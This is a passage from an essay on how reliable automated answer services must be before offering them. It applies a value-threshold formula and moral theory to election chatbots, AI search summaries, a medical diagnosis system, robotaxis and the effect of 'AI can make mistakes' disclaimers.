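Counting incomplete answers as wrong reverses the result. In June 2026, De la Fuente and her co-authors at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six chatbots 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Of the English answers, 12% were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% were unclear or incomplete, meaning the main point was right but a voter who followed the answer could still have had a ballot rejected or been turned away. The average value is 0.40 if only the outdated and inaccurate answers count as wrong. If the incomplete ones count too,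 only 71% were right and the average value falls to −0.45. GPT-5.5, the best of the six, gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, so it would clear the lower threshold on either count.

These figures may overstate the usual error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, asked each question only once, and reached five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces. Another set of tests in 2026 had much better results. CyberScoop reports that two AI models' error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and the tools linked to a state election website in fewer than 40% of cases.

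The task also matters, since a service might meet the threshold for stating a deadline but not for listing everyone on a ballot. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every U.S. county. The guides were frequently wrong. One from ChatGPT, for an address in Missouri, included a Senate seat that wasn't on the ballot.

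The value assumed for the official page is also disputable, since some people won't find the page or will misread it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found little evidence that using chatbots leaves people less informed about politics. For general political knowledge, then, the usual alternatives may be no better than a chatbot. But someone can be well informed about tax policy and still miss the registration deadline. Even if the official page were worth only 0.5, the threshold would be 0.90, and the October average would still fall short.

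### Fault in taking on the task

If a service falls below the threshold even though its engineers are doing everything they can, then on the stakes view the provider is at fault for deciding to offer it.

Holly Smith's paper "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) analyses faults that precede the harm. A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He meant well, but he hadn't read a warning in a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith calls this earlier failure a "benighting act" because it left him in the dark about the danger when he treated the baby. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting the journal, as they do about the lifeguard who missed part of her training. A provider is in a similar position when it chooses to launch a voting service without measuring how often the service is wrong, even if its engineers don't know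 that a particular deadline is out of date.

The Roman jurist Gaius, writing in the second century, stated the maxim *imperitia culpae adnumeratur*, "lack of skill counts as fault". Under Roman law, for example, a mule driver was liable if his animals ran someone over because he lacked the skill to control them or the strength to hold them, even if he had pulled on the reins as hard as he could. Gaius explained that people shouldn't take on work when they know, or ought to know, that their weakness will endanger others.

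Taken literally, the maxim is too strict. Nobody could learn to drive mules if every beginner were at fault for trying, although a beginner can practise on a quiet road next to someone experienced. It also seems wrong to blame a passenger who grabs the reins after the driver collapses. Under the formula, the passenger is not at fault, because the alternative is a runaway cart, which puts *a* so far below zero that even a clumsy attempt clears the threshold. The surgeon who operated on the torn artery was right for the same reason.

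Under a reasonable version of the maxim, a provider would be at fault for offering a service that it knows, or ought to know, falls below the threshold. Offering a service above the threshold would be justified, but the provider might still be to blame for particular errors if it left out an easy precaution.

AI companies have known for some time that they could decline to answer election questions. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Google restricted the election queries its chatbot would answer ahead of the 2024 American election. Anthropic announced a trial in which Claude would direct users with such questions to TurboVote, a voting-information site, saying it didn't train the model often enough to provide up-to-date election information. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude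 were starting to answer more questions about the midterms.

Chatbots had improved a great deal in those two years, and it is reasonable to take on a task after getting better at it. But each company had to decide that its chatbot was now good enough. De la Fuente and her co-authors published their results in September, so a company whose chatbot was still making the same kinds of mistake in late October would find it hard to claim that it couldn't have known.

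### Where help is scarce

Critics of a high bar worry about people who have no other source of information. A 98% accuracy threshold protects voters who could have used a good official page, but if applied to everyone, it would also take a service that is right 90% of the time away from people who have no such page or can't read it. Hard questions are often ones that few people can answer, so a strict rule may remove help where it is scarcest.

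The formula partly accounts for this objection, because the threshold falls as the alternative gets worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, prepared to vote in a school board election. He gave an AI system an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates were closest to his views. Many voters in his position would have skipped the video and guessed. If a voter would otherwise choose at random between two candidates, *q* is 0.5, and a system that is right 80% of the time is a big improvement.

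But the formula doesn't lower the threshold without limit. If someone would do nothing without an answer, *a* is 0 and the threshold can't fall below *c*/(*b* + *c*), or 0.80 in the voting example. A service less reliable than that makes even these people worse off on average, so withholding it does them no wrong, though they may have no other source of answers.

Services may also be least reliable for the people who need them most. Spanish-speaking voters have fewer official pages to consult, which lowers the threshold for a service in Spanish. De la Fuente and her co-authors found that 18% of the Spanish answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 12% of the English ones. An average Spanish answer is therefore worth 0.82 − 0.18 × 4, or 0.10, which is barely better than no answer. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were both accurate and complete, and if the incomplete ones count as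 wrong, the average value is −1.25. A lower threshold doesn't help these voters much if the service can't meet it. They would gain more from a better service or from official pages in Spanish.

A provider usually can't tell which users have an alternative, and many who have one will stop using it once a quick answer appears above the links. Suppose a service is right 86% of the time. Each user with no alternative gains 0.30 from an answer, while each user who would have read the official page loses 0.60. The total gains exceed the losses only if more than two-thirds of users had no alternative. A provider could keep the gains without the losses by sending voters to the official page where there is a good one and answering only where there isn't.

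The provider might also have caused the scarcity. If a chatbot drew so many readers away from a local newspaper that the paper closed, *a* would fall for everyone in the town, and so would the threshold. A chatbot that had missed the threshold while the newspaper was open would then meet it. To prevent this, a regulator could set *a* at what people would have had if the chatbot had never launched, although that gets harder to estimate over time.

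Finally, the formula adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. When a voter gets a wrong date, the person harmed is the one who would have benefited from a right one. When an overview falsely calls a shopkeeper a fraudster, the shopkeeper is harmed while the people searching get the benefits of the service. A provider can include that harm in *c*, which raises the threshold, but the shopkeeper may reasonably object to a calculation in which enough satisfied searchers could outweigh the harm.

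## The view that beating the available alternative is enough

Defenders of automated services point out that keeping a service off the market can also harm people. If the service makes fewer mistakes than whatever people use now, some people will lose money or die before it launches because of mistakes it would have avoided. These people are harder to identify than those the service harms, but they are just as badly off. On this view, a provider only has to show that its service makes fewer mistakes than the alternative, however hard the task is.

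This view offers a justification rather than an excuse, and the threshold formula supports it for people who will follow some answer anyway. Suppose people now rely on a source that is right 80% of the time. If a regulator insists on 99% and so turns away a service that is right 90% of the time, the decision causes a hundred extra wrong answers in every thousand.

### The argument about self-driving cars

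The best-known version of this argument concerns self-driving cars. "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect," Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road-safety agency, said in 2016, the year after 35,200 people died on the country's roads. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND, estimated how waiting would affect road deaths over time in hundreds of possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes this research, which compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than current American drivers with stricter policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

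The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the difference at thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

The reasoning is that if the cars improve at the same pace whether or not they are on sale, releasing them early saves lives in the meantime and causes no extra deaths later. If engineers also learn from driving on public roads, early release makes the cars safer sooner. Early release could still lead to more deaths overall if the cars turned out to be less safe than their tests suggested, or if an early crash led legislators to ban them for a decade.

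Self-driving cars have since done much better than 10%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Over about 50 million miles, its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's own figures, published in September 2026. Over 271 million miles, the company says, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

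Waymo's injury figure would satisfy even the 75% policy, but Kalra and Groves counted deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the distance Waymo covered, which is too few for a confident comparison. Waymo's crashes have also increased as its fleet has grown. They tripled in Los Angeles, according to Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, while the rate per mile fell. A defender of this view would judge Waymo by the rate, since humans would otherwise have driven most of those extra miles.

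The argument suits driving unusually well. Someone who doesn't take a robotaxi will usually travel by car anyway, so the alternative is a human driver, and police and insurers keep records of crashes. The argument is harder to apply to automated answers, because a person who doesn't get one might read a better page, ask a professional or do nothing, and nobody records the outcome.

### A diagnostic system and its human rivals

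Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on October 22, that compared an automated adviser called MAI-DxO with the professionals people would otherwise consult. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, while general physicians with textbooks and online references found it 36% of the time. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

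*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The doctor or machine starts with two or three sentences about a patient and may then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when it is specifically requested. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the doctor was on the wrong track. A second model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the diagnosis would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

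MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five members of a medical panel. One member keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary model identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

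The simulation did not measure whether any patient got better. None of the journal's 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds diseases that aren't there. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that researchers there will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently.

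A separate study in *Science* earlier in the year had a narrower result. An OpenAI model got emergency diagnoses right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion rather than make real-time decisions about a patient.

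### Better than a doctor and still not safe to act on

Suppose again that acting on a right answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one is worth −*c*, and doing nothing is worth 0. On the hard cases, acting on MAI-DxO's diagnosis is worth 0.83 − 0.17*c* on average, and acting on a physician's is worth 0.36 − 0.64*c*. MAI-DxO's advantage is therefore 0.47 + 0.47*c*. This is positive however serious a mistake is, and it grows as mistakes get more serious, so high stakes strengthen the case for choosing the machine over the physician.

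But acting on the machine's diagnosis is better than doing nothing only if 0.83 − 0.17*c* is above zero, so *c* must be less than about 4.9, or less than 4 for the emergency cases.

| Whose diagnosis | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 10 | Better than doing nothing if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, hard cases | 0.66 | 0.15 | −0.87 | 4.9 |
| Physicians, hard cases | −0.28 | −2.20 | −6.04 | 0.56 |
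| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 0.60 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 4.0 |
| Physicians, emergency cases | −0.06 | −1.65 | −4.83 | 0.89 |

If the treatment is a course of vitamins, a wrong diagnosis might do little harm, and acting on the machine's answer makes sense. If the treatment is to remove an organ, *c* could easily be 10, and nobody should operate based on either diagnosis alone. Beating a weak baseline therefore doesn't show that an answer is safe to act on. Physicians mostly avoid the large negative values in the table by ordering another test or referring the patient to someone else instead of acting on a guess. A hospital could require the same after a diagnosis from MAI-DxO.

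But doing nothing is worth less than 0 if an untreated patient will deteriorate. If it is worth −2, acting on the machine's diagnosis is the better choice until *c* reaches about 16.6. The table also assumes that the machine's mistakes are no worse than a doctor's. If a doctor's wrong diagnosis is worth −4, the machine's would have to be worth about −18 before it became better to follow the physicians. That is a wide margin, but nobody can be sure the machine's mistakes fall within it without knowing which illnesses it misses.

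### Which human, and doing which job?

"Better than a human" is an imprecise standard. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system should have to match the average person doing the task or the best one. They are discussing the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy".

The choice makes a large difference to Microsoft's results. EconoTimes reports that physicians without textbooks or online references scored 22% on the hard cases, so access to these added 14 points. In the earlier version of the study, which barred the doctors from searching online or using AI, the best of 21 scored 41%, about twice the average. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Many of them would have sent such a patient to a specialist, and neither version tested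 specialist teams. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a whole hospital.

The baseline should be the care the patient would otherwise get. For someone at a remote clinic, that may well be one generalist with a textbook, and Microsoft's comparison is then a reasonable guide. The patients in the journal got better care than that. Their doctors eventually worked out the diagnoses, sometimes after long delays, and the test could grade answers only because they had. For those patients, it would be fairer to check whether the machine could have reached the diagnosis sooner or with fewer tests.

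Defenders of the view can fairly reply that holding a service to the standard of the world's best specialists would deny it to people who will never see one. But the available alternative improves over time. Doctors increasingly have AI tools, and a system that beats an unaided doctor in 2026 may not beat a doctor who uses the previous year's version of that system. A provider whose system once beat the alternative would have to keep checking that it still does.

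How accurate a system needs to be depends on its role as well as on the available alternative. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients for skin cancer every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if their general practitioner notices a suspicious mole. A system that replaced the dermatologists' check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, but one that added a check to ordinary GP visits could be less accurate and still help.

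Suppose ten patients in a thousand have melanoma, the GP spots seven of them, and an app finds only half of all melanomas. If the app replaced the GP, five patients would go home undiagnosed instead of three. If it checked the patients whom the GP had cleared, it might find one or two of the three melanomas that the GP missed. If it also flagged 5% of the healthy patients, about 50 people would see a dermatologist needlessly, which may be acceptable. The gain would be smaller if the app tended to miss the same melanomas as the GP, or if the GP looked less carefully because of the app.

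The app would have a poor record in either role, but even a useless app can have an excellent one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin-cancer app that advertised 99.8% accuracy. If two people in a thousand had melanoma, a program that told everyone they were healthy would be just as accurate. It might even be more accurate than a careful dermatologist, who would raise a few false alarms.

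### One mistake repeated many times

Another objection is that human mistakes are scattered, whereas a popular system can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Repetition can matter because the harm sometimes depends on how the errors are distributed. If a thousand voters across the country turn up on the wrong day, they will rarely change a result, but a thousand in one town might change who becomes its mayor. Where a thousand wrong answers do the same total harm either way, it is hard to see why repetition should matter.

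Repetition also makes second opinions less useful. Suppose two doctors each misdiagnose 20% of patients, and their mistakes are independent. A patient who sees both will get two wrong answers 4% of the time. If both doctors start relying on one system that is wrong 10% of the time, each makes half as many mistakes, but the patient gets two wrong answers 10% of the time. A comparison of average error rates would show only the drop in each doctor's mistakes. The doctors may also agree more often, which makes a wrong answer look better supported.

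The best reply is that a repeated mistake is easier to correct. A doctor who learns of an error can avoid it with the next patient, but this doesn't help other doctors' patients. A provider can correct a wrong deadline or a flaw in a car's software for every user at once. Providers have this advantage if they look for errors and act on reports of them. A provider that makes errors hard to report loses it, while its mistakes still repeat across users.

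### Are people better informed by summaries than by links?

Neither Oumi nor Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the ordinary links below them, which is the obvious comparison. An overview that is right 91% of the time could improve on the links if people often click on bad pages or misread good ones. It could also leave people worse informed if it keeps them from reaching a page that is nearly always right.

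In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to research and compare products, randomly giving them either a search tool built on a language model or a traditional search engine. People with the language model finished faster and were about as accurate as those with the search engine when the model's information was reliable, but they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded warnings on doubtful passages helped people catch many more of the mistakes.

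Models have improved a great deal since those experiments, so the tool's error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of today's services. People's readiness to accept a fluent answer may have changed less. If so, they won't correct much of a summary themselves, and how well informed they are depends heavily on its accuracy.

Melumad and Yun (2025) studied a different kind of loss in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*. In one experiment, people who learned about a topic from Google's AI Overviews came away with shallower knowledge than those who used its standard links. Shallower knowledge matters little to someone looking up the height of a mountain, but it matters more to someone deciding how to treat a child's fever.

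The UK AI Security Institute's study of political knowledge was more favourable and found little evidence that chatbots leave people less informed. None of these findings show whether Google's users are better off overall with overviews. Google could test this by turning overviews off for a random sample of searches and then asking people what they had learned. Until it publishes results from a test like that, the claim that users are better off is plausible for some questions but untested for most.

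### New victims

A system that is clearly better on average can still harm people who would otherwise have been fine. Robotaxis that crash a fifth as often as human drivers will still hit some people whom a human driver would have missed. Those people might find no comfort in the number of crashes prevented elsewhere.

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, gives weight to this complaint. On Scanlon's account, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To find out what people could reasonably reject, contractualists compare one person's objection with another's, rather than adding up small benefits to a million people until the total outweighs a death. But they disagree about whether to assess objections before or after anyone knows who will be harmed.

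Johann Frick defends the first approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand would probably die.

*Ex ante* contractualism bases each child's objection on that child's prospects before the event. Most parents would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to avoid certain paralysis, so on this view every child has a stronger objection to the first vaccine, and the second is the right choice. Frick argues that if a doctor should give the second vaccine to a single child, giving it doesn't become wrong because many other children face the same gamble.

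In the after-the-event, or *ex post*, version, the strength of objections depends on how things will turn out. Sophia Reibetanz argued in "Contractualism and Aggregation" (1998) that if we know a principle will lead to someone being harmed, we should count that person's objection in full, even if we don't yet know who it will be. We can be practically certain that some children will die from the second vaccine. An objection to dying is stronger than anyone's objection to a paralysed leg, so the first vaccine is the right choice.

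The after-the-event version is hard to follow in practice, because almost everything useful, from delivery vans to peanut butter, will eventually kill somebody while bringing everyone else only a modest benefit. The before-the-event version avoids this problem, but Barbara Fried argued in "Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?" (2012) that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation. If everyone faces the same risks, asking what is best for each person's prospects gives much the same answer as adding up the harms and benefits.

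The two differ when some people face higher risks than others. Imagine a telephone line that a million callers a year use to find out whether they need urgent care. Its nurses miss a serious illness in 300 callers, and a proposed automated system would miss only 100. If nobody can predict which callers the system will fail, each person's risk falls from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and nobody has grounds to object to the switch in advance.

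Now suppose that 60 of the 100 missed callers will come from a group of 20,000 whose dialect the system often mishears. The nurses would have missed six callers from this group. Switching to the system raises the group's risk from 3 in 10,000 to 30 in 10,000 and lowers everyone else's from 3 to about 0.4. The increase in risk for each dialect speaker is about ten times the reduction for any other caller, so the switch is not justified under the before-the-event version, even though the system still misses 100 illnesses in total.

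The after-the-event version is more permissive here. A missed illness is equally bad for whoever has it, so someone the machine fails and someone the nurses fail have equally strong objections. If numbers can break the tie, as Scanlon allows, the machine is the better choice because it misses 100 illnesses to the nurses' 300. But this seems to overlook that the dialect speakers would bear most of the remaining errors for a benefit that goes entirely to others. Under both versions, it would be better to keep the nurses for the dialect speakers and let the machine answer everyone else, which would leave about 46 missed illnesses a year.

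Critics object that before-the-event contractualism makes too much depend on what we know. A provider that never tests its service on different groups can honestly say that, as far as it knows, everyone's risk falls. Its ignorance shouldn't count in its favour when it could have run the tests, just as a doctor who gives a baby too much oxygen isn't excused by having left the relevant journal unread. City-wide or national averages can hide similar differences. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out one city as an exception to the overall result.

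A before-the-event defence must also hold for affected third parties. It works fairly well for robotaxis. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was greater for pedestrians and cyclists, so people who never ride in its cars still have reason to welcome them. The defence is weaker for a shopkeeper whom an overview falsely calls a fraudster. Before overviews existed, a false accusation would usually have needed a person to make it, and finding information faster does little to compensate the shopkeeper for this new risk.

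### How much safer people want machines to be

Many people say that matching human performance isn't enough. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports a survey of 499 people about the risks from human-driven and self-driving vehicles. Respondents found the two equally tolerable only if the self-driving vehicle was four to five times as safe. Half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Waymo's vehicles are about five and a half times as safe as human drivers by its injury figure, and a little over three times as safe by the independent crash figure.

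Part of this demand may come from overconfidence. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in another paper called *How safe is safe enough?*, found that people's tendency to think they drive better than average makes them reluctant to switch to a self-driving car unless it is extremely safe. That reluctance is sensible for an excellent driver, whose alternative is safer than average. But not everyone who believes they drive better than average can be right, and those who are wrong would be safer in a car they consider too dangerous.

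Surveys of this kind are better evidence of what people will buy than of what a regulator should forbid. Someone who refuses a robotaxi that is twice as safe as their own driving mostly puts themselves at risk, and perhaps they are entitled to. If their preference became law, the extra deaths would include passengers who would have accepted the ride and pedestrians who had no say in the choice.

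## The view that a warned user accepts the errors

If people may refuse a robotaxi that drives better than they do, they may presumably also choose a less reliable source of information. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions gets an answer at once, and she has little to complain about if it is wrong, because she knew that strangers make mistakes. Providers who rely on disclaimers say that someone who uses an answer service after reading "AI can make mistakes" has just as little to complain about.

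At its strongest, this defence is an argument that users should set the acceptance threshold themselves. It doesn't depend on whether the provider took care or whether users are better off overall. The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and what else the user could consult, and the user often knows both while the provider usually knows neither. She knows whether she is settling a bet or catching the last train home, and whether there is a timetable on the wall. A regulator who sets one threshold for everybody will be too strict about the bet or too lax about the train. If the provider is honest about how reliable its answers are, each user can decide how far to rely on them, and adults are entitled to choose speed over accuracy.

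### What an honest notice would contain

People accept only the risks they know about. A rugby player accepts bruises, but not the danger from a goalpost the club forgot to bolt down. To accept an answer service's errors in this sense, a user would need to know roughly how often it is wrong on questions like hers, whether this answer is doubtful, and how to check it easily.

A transcription service might tell customers that it gets about one word in twenty wrong in recordings of meetings, underline the words most likely to be wrong, and play the recording when someone clicks on a word. A journalist who quotes an underlined word without listening to the recording can hardly blame the service if the word is wrong.

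Users need to know the error rate to judge when checking is worth the trouble. In the voting example, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −4. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it unchecked is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average. If checking always reveals the right answer, checking first is worth 1 minus the time and effort it takes, measured on the same scale. Checking is therefore worthwhile whenever that time and effort comes to less than 5(1 − *p*). This threshold is 0.45 for a service that is wrong 9% of the time and 0.05 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. Someone who mistakes the 9% service for the 1% one will skip many checks that she ought to make. She can make the same mistake by relying on an average error rate for all questions if the service is much worse at her kind of question.

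The rate also has to describe the results people get when they use the service, which can be very different from the model's own score. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to AI errors. In one, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. The language models, which are now old, identified the relevant conditions 94.9% of the time on their own, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A notice advertising the model's 95% accuracy would have badly misled users about the results they could expect.

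Checking becomes practical when a service signals which answers are doubtful. Suppose a service is wrong 9% of the time and marks ten answers in every hundred as doubtful. If 81% of the marked answers and 1% of the others are wrong, a user who checks those ten will catch about eight of the nine mistakes. If she checked ten answers at random, she would catch about one. She also needs something to check them against. A link is only useful if the page supports the answer, and Oumi found that the pages linked in AI Overviews often did not.

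The warning "AI can make mistakes" contains none of this information. It would be equally true of a service that got one answer in a million wrong and one that got half of them wrong. Similarly, a restaurant that printed "our food may contain nuts" under every dish would give a customer with a nut allergy reason to worry but no help in choosing what to order. If she ate there anyway and fell ill, it would be a stretch to say that she had accepted the nuts in her food.

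### Whether people check

The warning "Check important info" relies on people checking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the best-known evidence on this, used browsing records from March 2025 for 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, people clicked on a link inside it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on a result in 15% of visits. They closed the browser after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

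A user who doesn't click isn't necessarily careless. Someone settling a quiz question may not mind being wrong, and someone who searches again may be checking the answer that way. Summaries may also appear more often on questions that need less reading. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the same records to account for the length and form of each query and each person's habits. The differences remained, but such records can't show that the summaries caused them.

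*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and report that searches with no clicks rose by 34.5%. Links inside the overviews received only about 8% of all clicks.

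So when Google shows people an overview, they open fewer of the pages that might reveal a mistake in it. Agarwal and Sen didn't measure whether the overviews were right, and many of the visits that the overviews prevented would have confirmed the answer. But the figures are evidence against the idea that most users treat an overview as a tip to verify.

The experiment also bears on whether users chose to accept some errors in return for convenience, as the disclaimer implies. In a survey at the end of the two weeks, people who had stopped seeing overviews rated the ease of finding information and the quality of the results about as highly as everyone else did. A survey of general impressions could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search, so the convenience may be real. Still, Google shows overviews by default, and someone who types a query into an ordinary search box hasn't obviously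 asked for one. Some people did show a firm preference. When the extension sent another group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query, many of them tried to bypass it with other extensions.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. Half the students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

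The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The experiment was too small to rule out that the warning halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice about half the weight that people in similar experiments usually give an adviser, so there was little room for a warning to lower it further. A warning might have more effect on people who trust chatbots too much, though they may also be the least likely to read it.

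Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. One reason is that a warning can make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. In an experiment with 400 people by Bo and colleagues, a permanent disclaimer and two other measures each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions. But none of the three did much to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, and some participants became more confident after choosing badly. Spearing and colleagues also lowered people's trust in AI as a source, but particular false claims written by AI still influenced their reasoning.

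Notices that gave users more information worked better. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and others in which people caught more of a system's mistakes, in three kinds of task, when told where it tended to fail. Steyvers and colleagues found that people could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a model's wording matched its actual confidence. The colour-coded warnings in Spatharioti and Rothschild's product-search experiment were similarly specific.

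Sources also help, but explanations can do harm. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. When Theta explained its answers, people relied more on both right and wrong answers. When it gave sources, they relied more on the right answers and less on the wrong ones. Explanations may have increased reliance by making the answers feel complete, whereas people could look at the sources for themselves.

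These experiments support the view more than they support current practice. People can adjust their reliance when a notice contains specific information, but a general warning is easier to write and never goes out of date. The company that issues the warning also advertises the service, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that calling a product reliable invites people to treat its answers as already checked. Relevant warnings may also be missing in high-stakes subjects. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and others of Google searches about baby care and pregnancy, which found that the overviews often lacked medical warnings.

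### Learning from the errors themselves

Several experiments suggest that the difficulty of a task makes it harder for users to notice a service's mistakes and to draw sensible conclusions from them. This would weaken the argument that users don't need a detailed notice because they will learn how reliable a service is by using it.

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences by shoppers, each with a program's guess about whether it described a laptop or a jacket. Some sentences were easy ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), while others gave no real clue. Three versions of the program each made eight mistakes, so all were right 73% of the time. People estimated this figure at 66% for the version that failed on easy sentences, 73% for the one that failed on difficult sentences, and 78% for the one that failed on impossible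 sentences.

This is partly because people overlooked the harder mistakes. The version of the program that failed on the impossible sentences gave the official answer to them only two times in ten, but people agreed with it 67% of the time. Some said they went along with the program when in doubt. This is a problem for the view that users will learn from experience, because people often consult an answer service about things they can't judge for themselves.

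*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) examines what people infer from mistakes they do see. ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023, was given 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them and was no more likely to fail the ones people found hard, but participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They also lowered their estimate of its chances on another problem more after learning that it had failed an easy problem than after learning that it had failed a hard one. That inference would be sensible for a human pupil but was misleading here.

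Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern with a parenting chatbot called Dewey. They showed parents real answers that missed the point of the question. Other parents had rated these answers equally useless, but some misunderstandings were ones a person might have made and others were bizarre. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the bizarre ones asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones, even though most of Dewey's answers were good.

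The latest of these experiments gave people a financial stake in their opinions. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues recruited 577 American adults to use a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with forks. It failed on one, three or five of them. Half the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the others saw it fail on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results.

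Next, they bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and got to use the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

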